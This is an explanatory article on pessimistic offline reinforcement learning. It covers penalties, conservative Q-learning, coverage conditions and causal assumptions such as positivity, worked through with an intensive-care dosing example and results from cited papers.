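# What pessimistic offline reinforcement learning assumes about how its data was gathered

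## Learning from logged decisions without trying anything new

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. It usually learns by trial and error, acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning (called batch reinforcement learning in older papers), the program learns from existing data without trying actions itself. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a dataset that is collected once and stays fixed throughout training; the learned decision rule is put to use only after training ends. Pessimistic offline methods rank decision rules by a low estimate of how well each would do, and they lower the estimate most where the data are thinnest.

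Learning from logged decisions is most appealing where experiments can hurt people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that in medicine or education the patients and students are part of the environment. Nobody can simulate them accurately, and an algorithm that tries out poor decisions on real ones can do serious harm. Records of normal operations, however, already exist. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated level of confidence, that it improves on current practice. How far such a certificate can be trusted depends on how the records were gathered.

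### The decision problem and the log

Suppose an intensive care unit treats patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Every four hours the staff record vital signs and laboratory results and choose no dose, a low dose or a high dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The standard mathematical model of this problem is a Markov decision process, which has states $s$ (here the recorded measurements), actions $a$ (the doses), transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the patient's next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, the patient's earlier history does not improve the prediction of the next state.

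A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each dose in each state. Its value is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

If the reward is 1 when a patient leaves the unit alive and 0 otherwise, then with $\gamma$ close to 1 the value is close to the survival rate. Many learning algorithms work with a finer quantity, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the value of giving dose $a$ in state $s$ now and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of this dose to the value of the next one:

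$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

The behavior policy, $\pi_b$, is whatever produced the recorded decisions. In the hospital, it results from guidelines, habits and the judgment of many doctors, and nobody wrote it down as a formula. Each log entry $(s,a,r,s')$ records a patient's measurements, the dose, the reward and the next measurements. The propensity $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the doctors give dose $a$ to a patient in recorded state $s$. The support of the behavior policy is the set of state-action pairs that it produces with positive probability. Coverage is the degree to which the log represents the states and doses that some other policy would visit.

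Theorists usually add an assumption about sampling. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state it in two parts: the pairs $(s,a)$ come from some unknown distribution, and each next state is drawn from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. The first part allows the doctors almost any prescribing habits. The causal questions below depend on the second part.

### Why ordinary value learning fails on a fixed log

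Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms, goes through the data and moves each estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum runs over all doses, including those that no doctor gave to such a patient. The estimates for those doses are extrapolated from other cases and may be too high or too low. The maximum tends to pick out the ones that are too high. Say the true chance of survival is 0.7 under each of the three doses and the estimates are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The target then uses 0.9, and later updates carry the excess back to earlier states.

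Learning from logged data can fail even when there is only one decision to make. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions, which can be read as two treatments. One raises a health score by 1 point on average and the other by 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The log holds many records of the better treatment and only one of the worse. Choosing the treatment with the higher recorded average then picks the worse one at least 7.5 percent of the time, however many records of the better one there are. (The actual figure settles near 16 percent.) The error persists because the one patient given the worse treatment may have done well by chance.

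An algorithm that can experiment corrects such an overestimate by trying the overrated treatment, observing a worse result than predicted and lowering the estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term "extrapolation error" for the error that remains without such trials, which comes from a mismatch between the state-action pairs in the dataset and those the evaluated policy would visit. The paper traces this error to several causes. Data for a pair may be missing, a handful of records may misrepresent the true transition probabilities, and training weights each pair by how often it occurs in the log, so the fit can be poor on the pairs the new policy favors.

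Their experiments used a simulated one-legged robot and DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. In one test, two copies of the algorithm learned from an identical stream of data, but only one chose the actions that generated it. The other did far worse in every trial. In another test, the log came from a trained expert, and the learner soon drifted toward actions the expert did not take, while its value estimates diverged. A large, deliberately varied log did not prevent the failure either. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern on Atari games, where existing algorithms performed worse than the policy that had produced the log. These are old algorithms on simulated tasks, and later ones do better, but the two-treatment example shows that the mechanism can operate without a neural network or a long sequence of decisions.

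### Three families of pessimistic methods

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several groups arrived at the same remedy at about the same time, which was to optimize a lower confidence bound (a number that the true value exceeds with high probability) instead of the best guess. Methods differ in where they apply this caution. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes methods that penalize uncertainty, methods that regularize the value function and methods that constrain the policy.

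The uncertainty penalty is the most literal version. Chen and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities by their frequencies in the log, $\hat P$, and then repeat the update

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')-b(s,a),\;0\Big\}$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is the highest current estimate in state $s'$. In its simplest form the penalty $b(s,a)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, with $N(s,a)$ the number of times the pair occurs in the log. For a dose that no doctor ever gave in that state, the penalty is as large as the largest possible value, so the estimate drops to zero, as if the patient were certain to die. In the two-treatment example, with 100 records against one and a confidence level of 90 percent, their formula subtracts about 0.3 points from the better treatment and about 3 from the worse. The worse one then wins less than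 once in 5,000 logs, compared with about once in six without the penalty.

Counting doesn't work when no two patients have the same measurements. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes a common substitute, which trains two value networks and uses the smaller of their estimates. The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half their difference, so that half-difference acts as the penalty. This is a rough measure, because two networks trained on the same log can produce similar estimates that are both wrong.

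Conservative Q-learning builds the caution into the training objective. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose $Q$ to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the log, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\hat\pi_b$ the recorded frequency of each dose, and $\alpha$ the strength of the effect. The squared term is ordinary value learning. The term in front of it pushes down the values of doses that the new policy favors and pushes up those of doses that the doctors gave. When the states are few enough to list in a table, the solution at each step is simply

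$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

The estimated value of a dose falls by $9\alpha$ if the new policy would give it half the time and the doctors gave it one time in twenty. If the proportions are reversed, it rises by $0.9\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, below its true value in every logged state. To keep the derivation simple, they assume that each action has a positive recorded frequency in each logged state. If a frequency were zero, the formula would divide by zero.

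The remaining family leaves the values alone and restricts the choice. In the version for finite problems, Fujimoto and colleagues change only the maximum in the Q-learning target, so that it runs over doses that occur in the log for that state:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in D}Q(s',a')$$

If every action has one fixed result and the log consists of whole trajectories, the learned policy does at least as well as the behavior policy from any logged state. Patients' responses are not fixed, so this result motivates using the method in the hospital but does not guarantee its performance there. For large problems, the same researchers train a generative model to propose actions resembling the logged ones and use the value network to choose among them. In their comparison, only this method matched or beat the behavior policy on every task. On one task, where the behavior policy was a noisy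 expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time, the learned policy clearly outperformed the expert, while plain imitation did not. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* objects that such constraints can be too strict to allow the best policy, and that the behavior policy may be hard to obtain.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) relates both penalties and restrictions to planning against unfavorable environments from a set that the data don't rule out. Methods that keep to logged actions treat the recorded transitions as the true ones, so every environment in their set has the same transitions for logged state-action pairs.

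### What would have happened under another dose

Recommending a dose means predicting what would happen if it were given to patients who may have received something else in the log. Statisticians write this with potential outcomes, a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. For a single decision, let $Y$ be 1 if the patient survives. Each patient has one potential outcome for each dose. $Y(\text{high})$ is what would happen under the high dose, and $Y(\text{none})$ is what would happen without the drug. The patient receives only one dose, so the record contains at most one of these outcomes.

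Choosing a good policy requires knowing $\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid S=s]$, the survival rate if every patient in recorded state $s$ received dose $a$. The log gives the survival rate only among patients in state $s$ who did receive $a$ and whose outcome was recorded. The two rates are equal under four conditions.

- Consistency: a patient who received dose $a$ has the outcome $Y(a)$. This fails if "high dose" in the records covers treatments that differ in ways that matter, such as a prompt infusion and one that started two hours late.
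- Ignorability: given the recorded state, the doctors' choice of dose carries no further information about what each dose would have led to. A confounder, meaning a cause of both the choice and the outcome, breaks this condition if it is hidden, that is, missing from the record.
- Positivity, also called overlap: every dose that one wants to evaluate had a positive propensity wherever the new policy would use it. If the doctors always treat patients below a certain blood pressure, the log contains nothing about leaving such patients untreated.
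- Complete recording: whether a case and its outcome enter the log does not depend on the outcome. If the unit loses track of patients whom it transfers to another hospital, and these are mostly the sickest, the remaining records show selection bias.

Each condition licenses part of one calculation. With $R=1$ for a patient whose outcome is on file,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid s,a]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a,R=1]$$

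The left equality follows from ignorability, the middle one from consistency, and the right one from complete recording. Positivity ensures that there are patients to average over. When there is a decision every four hours, the conditions must hold at each one.

When ignorability fails, the log can make a helpful treatment look harmful. In an invented example, half the patients in some recorded state look gray and clammy, which the doctors notice but the record omits. A drug raises survival from 40 to 50 percent among these patients and from 90 to 95 percent among the others. The doctors give it to 90 percent of the clammy patients and 10 percent of the rest. Survival in the log is then about 55 percent with the drug and 85 percent without it, even though the drug helps both groups. Both choices are common, so with a few thousand patients in this state, every count is large and every penalty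 based on counts is small.

The theory assumes that each recorded next state is a draw from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ and that the same $P$ will govern patients under the new policy. This is a strong assumption because it includes consistency, ignorability and complete recording. Jiang and Xie treat the case where the behavior policy depends on something outside the log as a separate problem that needs tools from causal inference.

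Positivity is different because pessimistic methods visibly respond to it. The penalty grows as records of a state-action pair become scarce, conservative Q-learning divides by the recorded frequency of the action, and the restricted maximum leaves out actions that never occur in the data. It is less clear whether these methods do without positivity or only avoid the questions that can't be answered without it. This leaves open which of the four conditions pessimism replaces and which it takes for granted.

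## What a pessimistic method is guaranteed to achieve

The central guarantee takes one line to prove when there is only one decision to make. Let $r(a)$ be the true average reward of action $a$, $\hat r(a)$ its average in the log and $b(a)$ its penalty. Suppose that every estimate lies within its penalty of the truth, so that $|\hat r(a)-r(a)|\le b(a)$ for all actions. A pessimistic method picks the action $\hat a$ with the largest value of $\hat r(a)-b(a)$. Then, for any other action $a$,

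$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a)$$

The left inequality holds because the estimate for the chosen action $\hat a$ is too high by at most its penalty. The middle one holds because the method chose $\hat a$ over $a$, and the right one holds because the estimate for $a$ is too low by at most its penalty. The chosen action is therefore worse than any other action by at most twice that other action's penalty.

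The penalty of the chosen action does not appear in the result. By contrast, a greedy learner, which picks the action with the highest average, can fall short of $a$ by as much as $b(a)$ plus the error bound of the action it picked. Jiang and Xie draw the general lesson that a method maximizing lower bounds falls short of a competing action by at most the amount it underestimates that action.

### The penalty formula and three doses

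Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use this penalty for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions, $n(a)$ is the number of records of action $a$, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that some estimate is off by more than its penalty. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of $n$ independent rewards differs from the true mean by more than $b$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nb^2}$. Setting this bound to $\delta/K$ and solving for $b$ gives the penalty. The error probabilities for the $K$ actions then add up to at most $\delta$.

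Take patients in one recorded state of the intensive care unit, with survival as the reward, three possible doses and $\delta=0.05$. The log might look like this:

| Dose | Records | Average survival | Penalty | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Low | 100 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| High | 4 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

A greedy learner picks the high dose because all four patients who received it survived, while the pessimistic method picks the low dose. Even if the true survival rate under the high dose were 0.5, all four patients would survive in one of every 16 logs on average.

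With 95 percent confidence, survival under the low dose is then at least about 0.60 and at most 0.10 below survival without the drug, which is twice the penalty of 0.05. The table gives a tighter limit of about 0.05 on this shortfall, because survival without the drug is at most 0.65. The guarantee is uninformative for the comparison with the high dose, because twice that dose's penalty is 1.55 and survival rates cannot differ by more than 1. The high dose may be the best of the three, but four records are too few to tell.

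How large the penalties are depends on how often the behavior policy took each action. Suppose an action makes up at least a fraction $1/C$ of the records in expectation. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, once the log is large enough, the pessimistic choice falls short of that action by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C\log(2K/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $N$ is the size of the whole log. For three doses, 10,000 records and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.06 against a dose that half the patients received. Against a dose that one patient in 50 received, it is 0.31.

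The same paper shows that for every log size from 500 records upward, there is a problem in which the best action accounts for more than 90 percent of the expected records, but a greedy learner still loses almost 0.3 on average. The loss comes from poor actions with very few records, as in the earlier two-treatment example.

### From one decision to a sequence

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the guarantee to a sequence of $H$ decisions with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. The algorithm starts at the last decision and works backward, applying the kind of penalized update that Chen and colleagues use, with a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ at decision $h$. Each look-ahead value is the immediate reward plus the lower estimate of everything that follows. As in the one-step case, the penalty must be large enough that, with probability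 at least $1-\xi$, the estimated look-ahead values are within $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ of the exact ones for all states, doses and decisions at once.

To see what follows, let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the exact look-ahead value minus the algorithm's final estimate. If $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the best one, the shortfall of $\hat\pi$ is at most

$$\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big]-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

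The left sum collects the errors along the path of the best policy, and the right sum collects them along the path of the learned one. Without a penalty, the right sum causes the trouble. The same data produced the errors and selected the policy, so the learned policy tends to visit states and doses whose values are too high, where $\iota_h$ is negative. Jin, Yang and Wang call this a spurious correlation. The penalty keeps $\iota_h$ between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$ everywhere, so the right sum can only reduce the shortfall. What remains is

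$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Suppose the best policy makes six decisions in a day, with an average penalty of 0.02 at five of them and 0.10 at the sixth. The bound is then 0.40. Over a week there are 42 decisions, and even a penalty of 0.02 at each gives a bound of 1.68, which is useless if survival is the only reward. A useful bound therefore requires far more data for long sequences than for single decisions.

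The hospital cannot calculate this bound exactly, because the expectation is over the states that the best policy would reach under the true transition probabilities. It can, however, read off the algorithm's lower estimate of the learned policy's value in the starting state. Since no estimate is too high, the policy's true value is, with the same probability, at least as high as this estimate. For the sort of certificate that Steier asks for, the lower estimate is more useful than the comparison with an unknown best policy, although it may be close to zero when the log contains little data.

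For continuous measurements, where counts are no use, Jin, Yang and Wang describe each state-action pair by a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The penalty becomes

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\text{log}}\phi\,\phi^\top$$

with $\beta$ a scaling constant. If each pair has a feature of its own, this reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, where $N_h$ counts the records at decision $h$. If pairs share features, a dose that nobody gave can receive a small penalty because its features resemble a combination of those in the log. That saves data when the linear description is right. When it is wrong, the penalty can be small where the error is large.

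The gap between theory and practice is wider with neural networks. According to Jiang and Xie, a common heuristic applies the linear formula to the features in a network's last layer, where the guarantee no longer holds. Many of the methods practitioners call pessimistic therefore use the theorem's idea without meeting its main condition.

### Covering one policy or all of them

The bound for sequences involves penalties along one path only. Rashidinejad and colleagues turn this into a condition on the log, which they call single-policy concentrability. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its time, with later decisions discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends on the pair $(s,a)$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of that pair in the log. The coefficient $C^{\pi}$ is the smallest number for which

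$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^{\pi}\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

If the log matches the policy exactly, $C^{\pi}$ is 1. If the policy spends 10 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 percent of the log, $C^{\pi}$ is at least 10. If the policy uses a pair that has zero probability in the log, $C^{\pi}$ is infinite.

For a finite number of states $S$, they prove that a version of value iteration with penalties has an expected shortfall of order

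$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^{\pi^*}}{(1-\gamma)^5N}}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The power of $1-\gamma$ is costly. At $\gamma=0.9$ it multiplies the quantity under the root by 100,000. They also prove a lower bound that applies to every possible method and that still grows with the coefficient, so better algorithms can reduce the price of poor coverage but not abolish it.

Methods without pessimism need $C^{\pi}$ to be small for every policy under consideration, even terrible ones, because the learner might pick any of them by mistake. Jiang and Xie compare the bounds for the two kinds of method, which are similar except that the bound without pessimism contains the largest coefficient over all policies, while the pessimistic bound contains the coefficient of a single comparator policy, which can be any policy. If the best policy has poor coverage, the pessimistic bound still applies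 to the second best, or to the doctors' own.

Covering all policies can be infeasible no matter how one collects the data. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. It is easy to cover one sequence well, but with three doses and 42 decisions there are more than $10^{20}$ sequences, too many for each to make up a reasonable share of any log.

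Pessimism thus weakens the positivity condition, which now has to hold only for the state-action pairs that the comparator policy visits. The coefficient is infinite if the data distribution leaves out even one of these pairs, however rarely the comparator visits it. Rashidinejad and colleagues note, though, that the analysis can set aside a small group of uncovered pairs by adding a term to the error bound for the time that the comparator spends on them.

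### Policy learning "without" overlap

The results so far need either few enough states to count or a correct model of how outcomes depend on states and actions. A different approach needs neither, provided that the propensities are known. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, consider one decision per patient and a fixed class of candidate policies, such as all short decision trees. Instead of penalizing individual actions, they penalize whole policies. Their method selects

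$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\big\{\hat Q(\pi)-R(\pi)\big\}$$

where $\hat Q(\pi)$ estimates the policy's average reward and $R(\pi)$ bounds the error of that estimate. The three inequalities at the start of this section then apply with policies in place of actions, and the shortfall is at most $2R(\pi^*)$.

For patient $t$ with recorded state $s_t$, dose $a_t$ and outcome $y_t$, write $e_t(s,a)$ for the propensity. The estimate is

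$$\hat Q(\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\hat\mu(s_t,\pi(s_t))+\frac{\mathbb{1}\{a_t=\pi(s_t)\}}{e_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))}\big(y_t-\hat\mu(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

The estimate starts with a prediction $\hat\mu$ from any model of outcomes and corrects it using the results of patients who received the dose that $\pi$ recommends. A patient whose dose had a probability of one in twenty counts twenty times, to represent similar patients who received something else. This weighting makes the estimate right on average even if the model of outcomes is poor.

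The weights also make the estimate noisy when propensities are small. The penalty $R(\pi)$ is a constant $\beta$ times the largest of three measures of that noise, of which the easiest to read is

$$\frac1T\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{e_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))}}$$

With 10,000 patients, this equals 0.014 if the policy's doses always had a propensity of one half and 0.10 if they always had a propensity of one in a hundred. If the propensity was zero for even one patient, the method sets the policy's estimate to minus infinity, which excludes the policy. The quotation marks in the title are apt because the method still needs overlap for the comparator, though not for any other policy.

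Suppose the best policy's doses have propensities of at least $C_*$ in every state. The shortfall then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{C_*T}$. The corresponding result for greedy learning replaces $C_*$ with the smallest propensity of any dose in any state. If the two numbers are 0.3 and 0.001, the greedy guarantee requires about 300 times as many patients for the same accuracy, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jin, Ren and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no method can improve on the $1/\sqrt{C_*T}$ rate by more than logarithmic factors.

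The constants in the guarantee are large. For three doses, the simplest nontrivial class of policies, 95 percent confidence and propensities of one half, the paper's formula gives a $\beta$ of about 59 with 10,000 patients. The bound on the shortfall is then about 1.7, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With a million patients, it is about 0.19. In practice, the paper recommends choosing $\beta$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one whose policies do best on records set aside for testing. This may well give better policies, but the theorem does not cover a $\beta$ below its threshold.

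#### Logs from experiments that adapt

Many modern logs come from systems that change their behavior as results arrive. An adaptive trial, for example, assigns fewer patients to a treatment that seems to be working less well. This breaks the usual assumption that records are independent, because the treatment given to patient 500 depends on what happened to the first 499. Adapting in this way also pushes some propensities toward zero.

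Jin, Ren and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds, with a larger $\beta$, as long as the propensities at each point are known. If the propensities of the best policy's doses fall no faster than $t^{-g}$ for some $g$ between 0 and 1, the bound on the shortfall shrinks like $T^{-(1-g)/2}$, again ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound takes four times as many patients when $g=0$, which gives the ordinary rate, and sixteen times as many when $g=1/2$. The propensities of inferior doses can fall much faster without affecting this rate.

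A well-functioning adaptive trial produces a log that suits a pessimistic learner, because the trial concentrates on the treatments worth comparing. But an unlucky trial may drop the best treatment after a few bad results. A pessimistic learner trained on that log will not select the dropped treatment, and its guarantee applies only to the treatments that the trial kept.

### What the proofs assume about the data

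The theorems assume little about how wisely the doctors chose. Jin, Yang and Wang even allow an adversary to choose the actions in response to everything that happened before. Their condition, which they call compliance, is that the recorded reward and next state follow the true probabilities of the decision problem, given the earlier records and the current state and action.

- **Outcomes follow the right probabilities.** This is the premise that contains consistency, ignorability and complete recording. Jin, Ren and colleagues state the ignorability part separately, as conditional independence between the dose and the potential outcomes given the recorded state and the history.
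- **The recorded state is sufficient.** The results for sequences need the Markov assumption.
- **Records vary independently, or depend on each other only in permitted ways.** Rashidinejad and colleagues assume independent draws of state-action pairs, and Jiang and Xie make the same simplification. Successive records of one patient violate it. The results for adaptive logs allow later actions to depend on earlier outcomes.
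- **Rewards have a known range.** Without one, a few records could hide an enormous loss, and Hoeffding's inequality would not apply.
- **Propensities are known.** Only the method of Jin, Ren and colleagues needs this. It is realistic for randomized trials and for software that chooses at random by a known rule. Nobody knows the doctors' propensities, and the paper leaves the extension to estimated ones open.
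- **The log covers the comparator.** The guarantee remains true without this, but the bound becomes too large to be of any use.

The proofs also rely on assumptions about the model, such as a finite set of states, linear features, or a class of functions that contains the true values.

Coverage is the only premise whose failure makes the penalties grow. If one of the conditions in the first item fails, the estimates can be off by more than their penalties, which stay small. In the earlier example of the clammy patients, the log understates survival with the drug by about 18 percentage points, but with 1,000 records of treated patients and two options, the penalty is less than 5 points. The chain of inequalities therefore fails at its first step, and the method withholds a drug that helps.

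### Falling short is different from doing harm

Even when every premise holds, the theorem limits only the difference between the learned policy's average reward and the comparator's. A small difference is reassuring if the comparator is good. Suppose a unit's doctors use two treatments, with survival rates of 10 and 12 percent, and never use a third that would save 90 percent. Given enough records, the pessimistic method picks the treatment with 12 percent survival, which fully satisfies the guarantee even though 88 percent of patients die.

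Rare disasters also have little effect on an average. A dose that kills one additional patient in a thousand lowers average survival by 0.001. In the three-dose example, reducing the penalty to 0.001 would take about 2.4 million records of each dose. With fewer records, the method can select the deadlier dose without violating any bound.

A policy can also improve the average outcome while harming some groups of patients. One that raises survival by 2 percentage points for 90% of patients and lowers it by 10 points for the other 10% raises average survival by 0.8 points. The bound of Jin, Yang and Wang holds separately for each starting state, which helps if the record identifies the harmed group. The other results concern an average over all patients. All of these results concern the logged reward, so an injury that the reward leaves out does not affect the bounds.

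A confidence level of $\delta = 0.05$ means that up to one log in twenty may produce misleading estimates, not that the policy fails for 5 percent of patients. A hospital with only one log cannot tell whether it has one of those.

### Whether pessimism is necessary

Pessimism's comparator guarantee doesn't make it the best response to uncertainty for every purpose. Jiang and Xie point out that maximizing the lowest plausible reward and minimizing the largest plausible shortfall from the best option can lead to different choices. Suppose the survival rate is between 0.4 and 0.6 under one treatment and between 0.3 and 0.7 under another. Pessimism picks the first because its lowest plausible rate is higher. But either treatment could turn out to be 0.3 worse than the other, so their largest possible shortfalls are equal. Tossing a coin for each patient cuts the largest possible shortfall to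 0.15, so someone who cares about missed improvement has reason to do that instead.

Copying the most frequent action in the log is simpler than pessimism and sometimes has a better guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action has a probability of more than one half in the log, the probability that copying fails falls exponentially with the number of records. When the best action has a probability of two thirds, 200 records bring the expected loss below one in 100,000, while the pessimistic bound for three actions is still about 0.38. They also prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal both for such logs and for more varied ones. Copying loses its advantage when there are several states, because the most frequent action can be wrong in some of them no matter how much data there is. Pessimism then achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors,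 without anyone having to specify how close the logged behaviour is to an expert's.

Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu raise a more general objection in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022). They report a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues that pessimism is only one of many heuristics that are minimax optimal, meaning optimal when methods are judged by their performance on the hardest problem. Pessimism stands out when the comparison gives less weight to problems in which the best policy is inherently hard to evaluate. Suppose one action is well known and another has rarely been tried. If the rare action is excellent, pessimism misses it, and if it is terrible, a bolder method may choose it, so both methods have a bad worst case. Preferring pessimism means counting the first mistake less because the log contained no good evidence for the better action.

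Gabbianelli and colleagues still use pessimism for a learner that acts repeatedly but sees only the rewards of another policy's actions. They divide each observed reward by the action's propensity plus a small constant, which makes the estimates slightly too low. Suppose there are three actions with propensities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Over 10,000 rounds, their upper bound on the total reward lost relative to always taking the first action is about 160. The standard analysis of the same algorithm without the constant gives a bound of about 2,100, because that bound depends on the rarest action even when the comparator never takes it. The algorithm without the constant may do better than its bound, so the comparison supports only the narrower claim that pessimism is an effective way to get guarantees that depend on the comparator.

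*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* challenges pessimism most directly, using a Bayesian method. Its first example has two actions, only one of which appears in the log, with a success rate of 0.5. With a large enough penalty, a pessimistic learner always chooses this familiar action. The Bayesian learner instead trains on many simulated worlds that fit the log, and the unfamiliar action is better in some and worse in others. It learns to try the unfamiliar action briefly after deployment, then settle on whichever action does better. Over 100 choices, it does slightly worse than the pessimistic learner if the unfamiliar action is worse, and clearly better if the unfamiliar action is better.

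The full algorithm, NEUBAY, had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets of simulated robot control, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with middling behavior and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. In one group of maze tasks it averaged 28.8 points, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learns a model of the environment. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average on the main group of locomotion tasks, and a large one reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4, but on one task a penalty nearly doubled the score. The researchers chose some of its settings by testing policies in the true environment, which is common for these benchmarks but which a hospital could not do. Even without a penalty, NEUBAY keeps some caution, because it stops its simulations where its models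 disagree more than they do anywhere in the log.

These results are a good argument against heavy penalties when a failed attempt does little harm and the system can keep learning after deployment. In the intensive care unit, however, briefly trying the unfamiliar action would mean experimenting on patients with a dose for which the log has no evidence.

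## Positivity and overlap: whether the data can answer the question

Positivity, the condition that the doctors had some chance of giving each dose under evaluation, has a strong and a weak form. Comparing every dose in every kind of patient, for a single decision, requires

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)>0\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and every state } s \text{ that occurs.}$$

Evaluating one policy $\pi$ requires this only for the doses that $\pi$ would give:

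$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\pi_b(a\mid s)>0$$

Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, stresses that the positivity condition depends on the question. When some kinds of patients always receive a drug, this isn't a problem for estimating survival if every patient received it, but it is for estimating how much the drug helps, because that also requires estimating those patients' survival without it.

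A propensity can be positive and still too small to be useful. Take two options, treatment and no treatment. Let $e(s)$ be the propensity of treatment, and let $v_1(s)$ and $v_0(s)$ be the variances of the outcome with and without it. In large samples, the variance of an estimate of the average effect from $n$ patients is at least

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{v_1(S)}{e(S)}+\frac{v_0(S)}{1-e(S)}\right]$$

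If the two variances are equal, changing every propensity from 0.5 to 0.01 makes this bound 25 times as large. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, explain that no well-behaved estimator can beat the bound without further assumptions. A regression model can report a narrower interval by extrapolating from other patients, but this only trades variance for bias. Many analysts therefore assume strict overlap, meaning that all propensities lie between some fixed $\eta$ and $1-\eta$.

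### Never given, or not given this time

Doctors may never give a treatment to certain patients because, for example, it is known to cause them a dangerous reaction. This is a structural violation of positivity, and Porter notes that it does not improve as the sample grows. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that when a propensity is zero, it is hard even to say what the missing potential outcome means.

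A chance violation occurs when the doctors could have given the treatment but happened not to. If a dose has a propensity of 1 percent for a given type of patient, it will be missing from more than a third of logs with 100 such patients. Collecting more records solves this problem.

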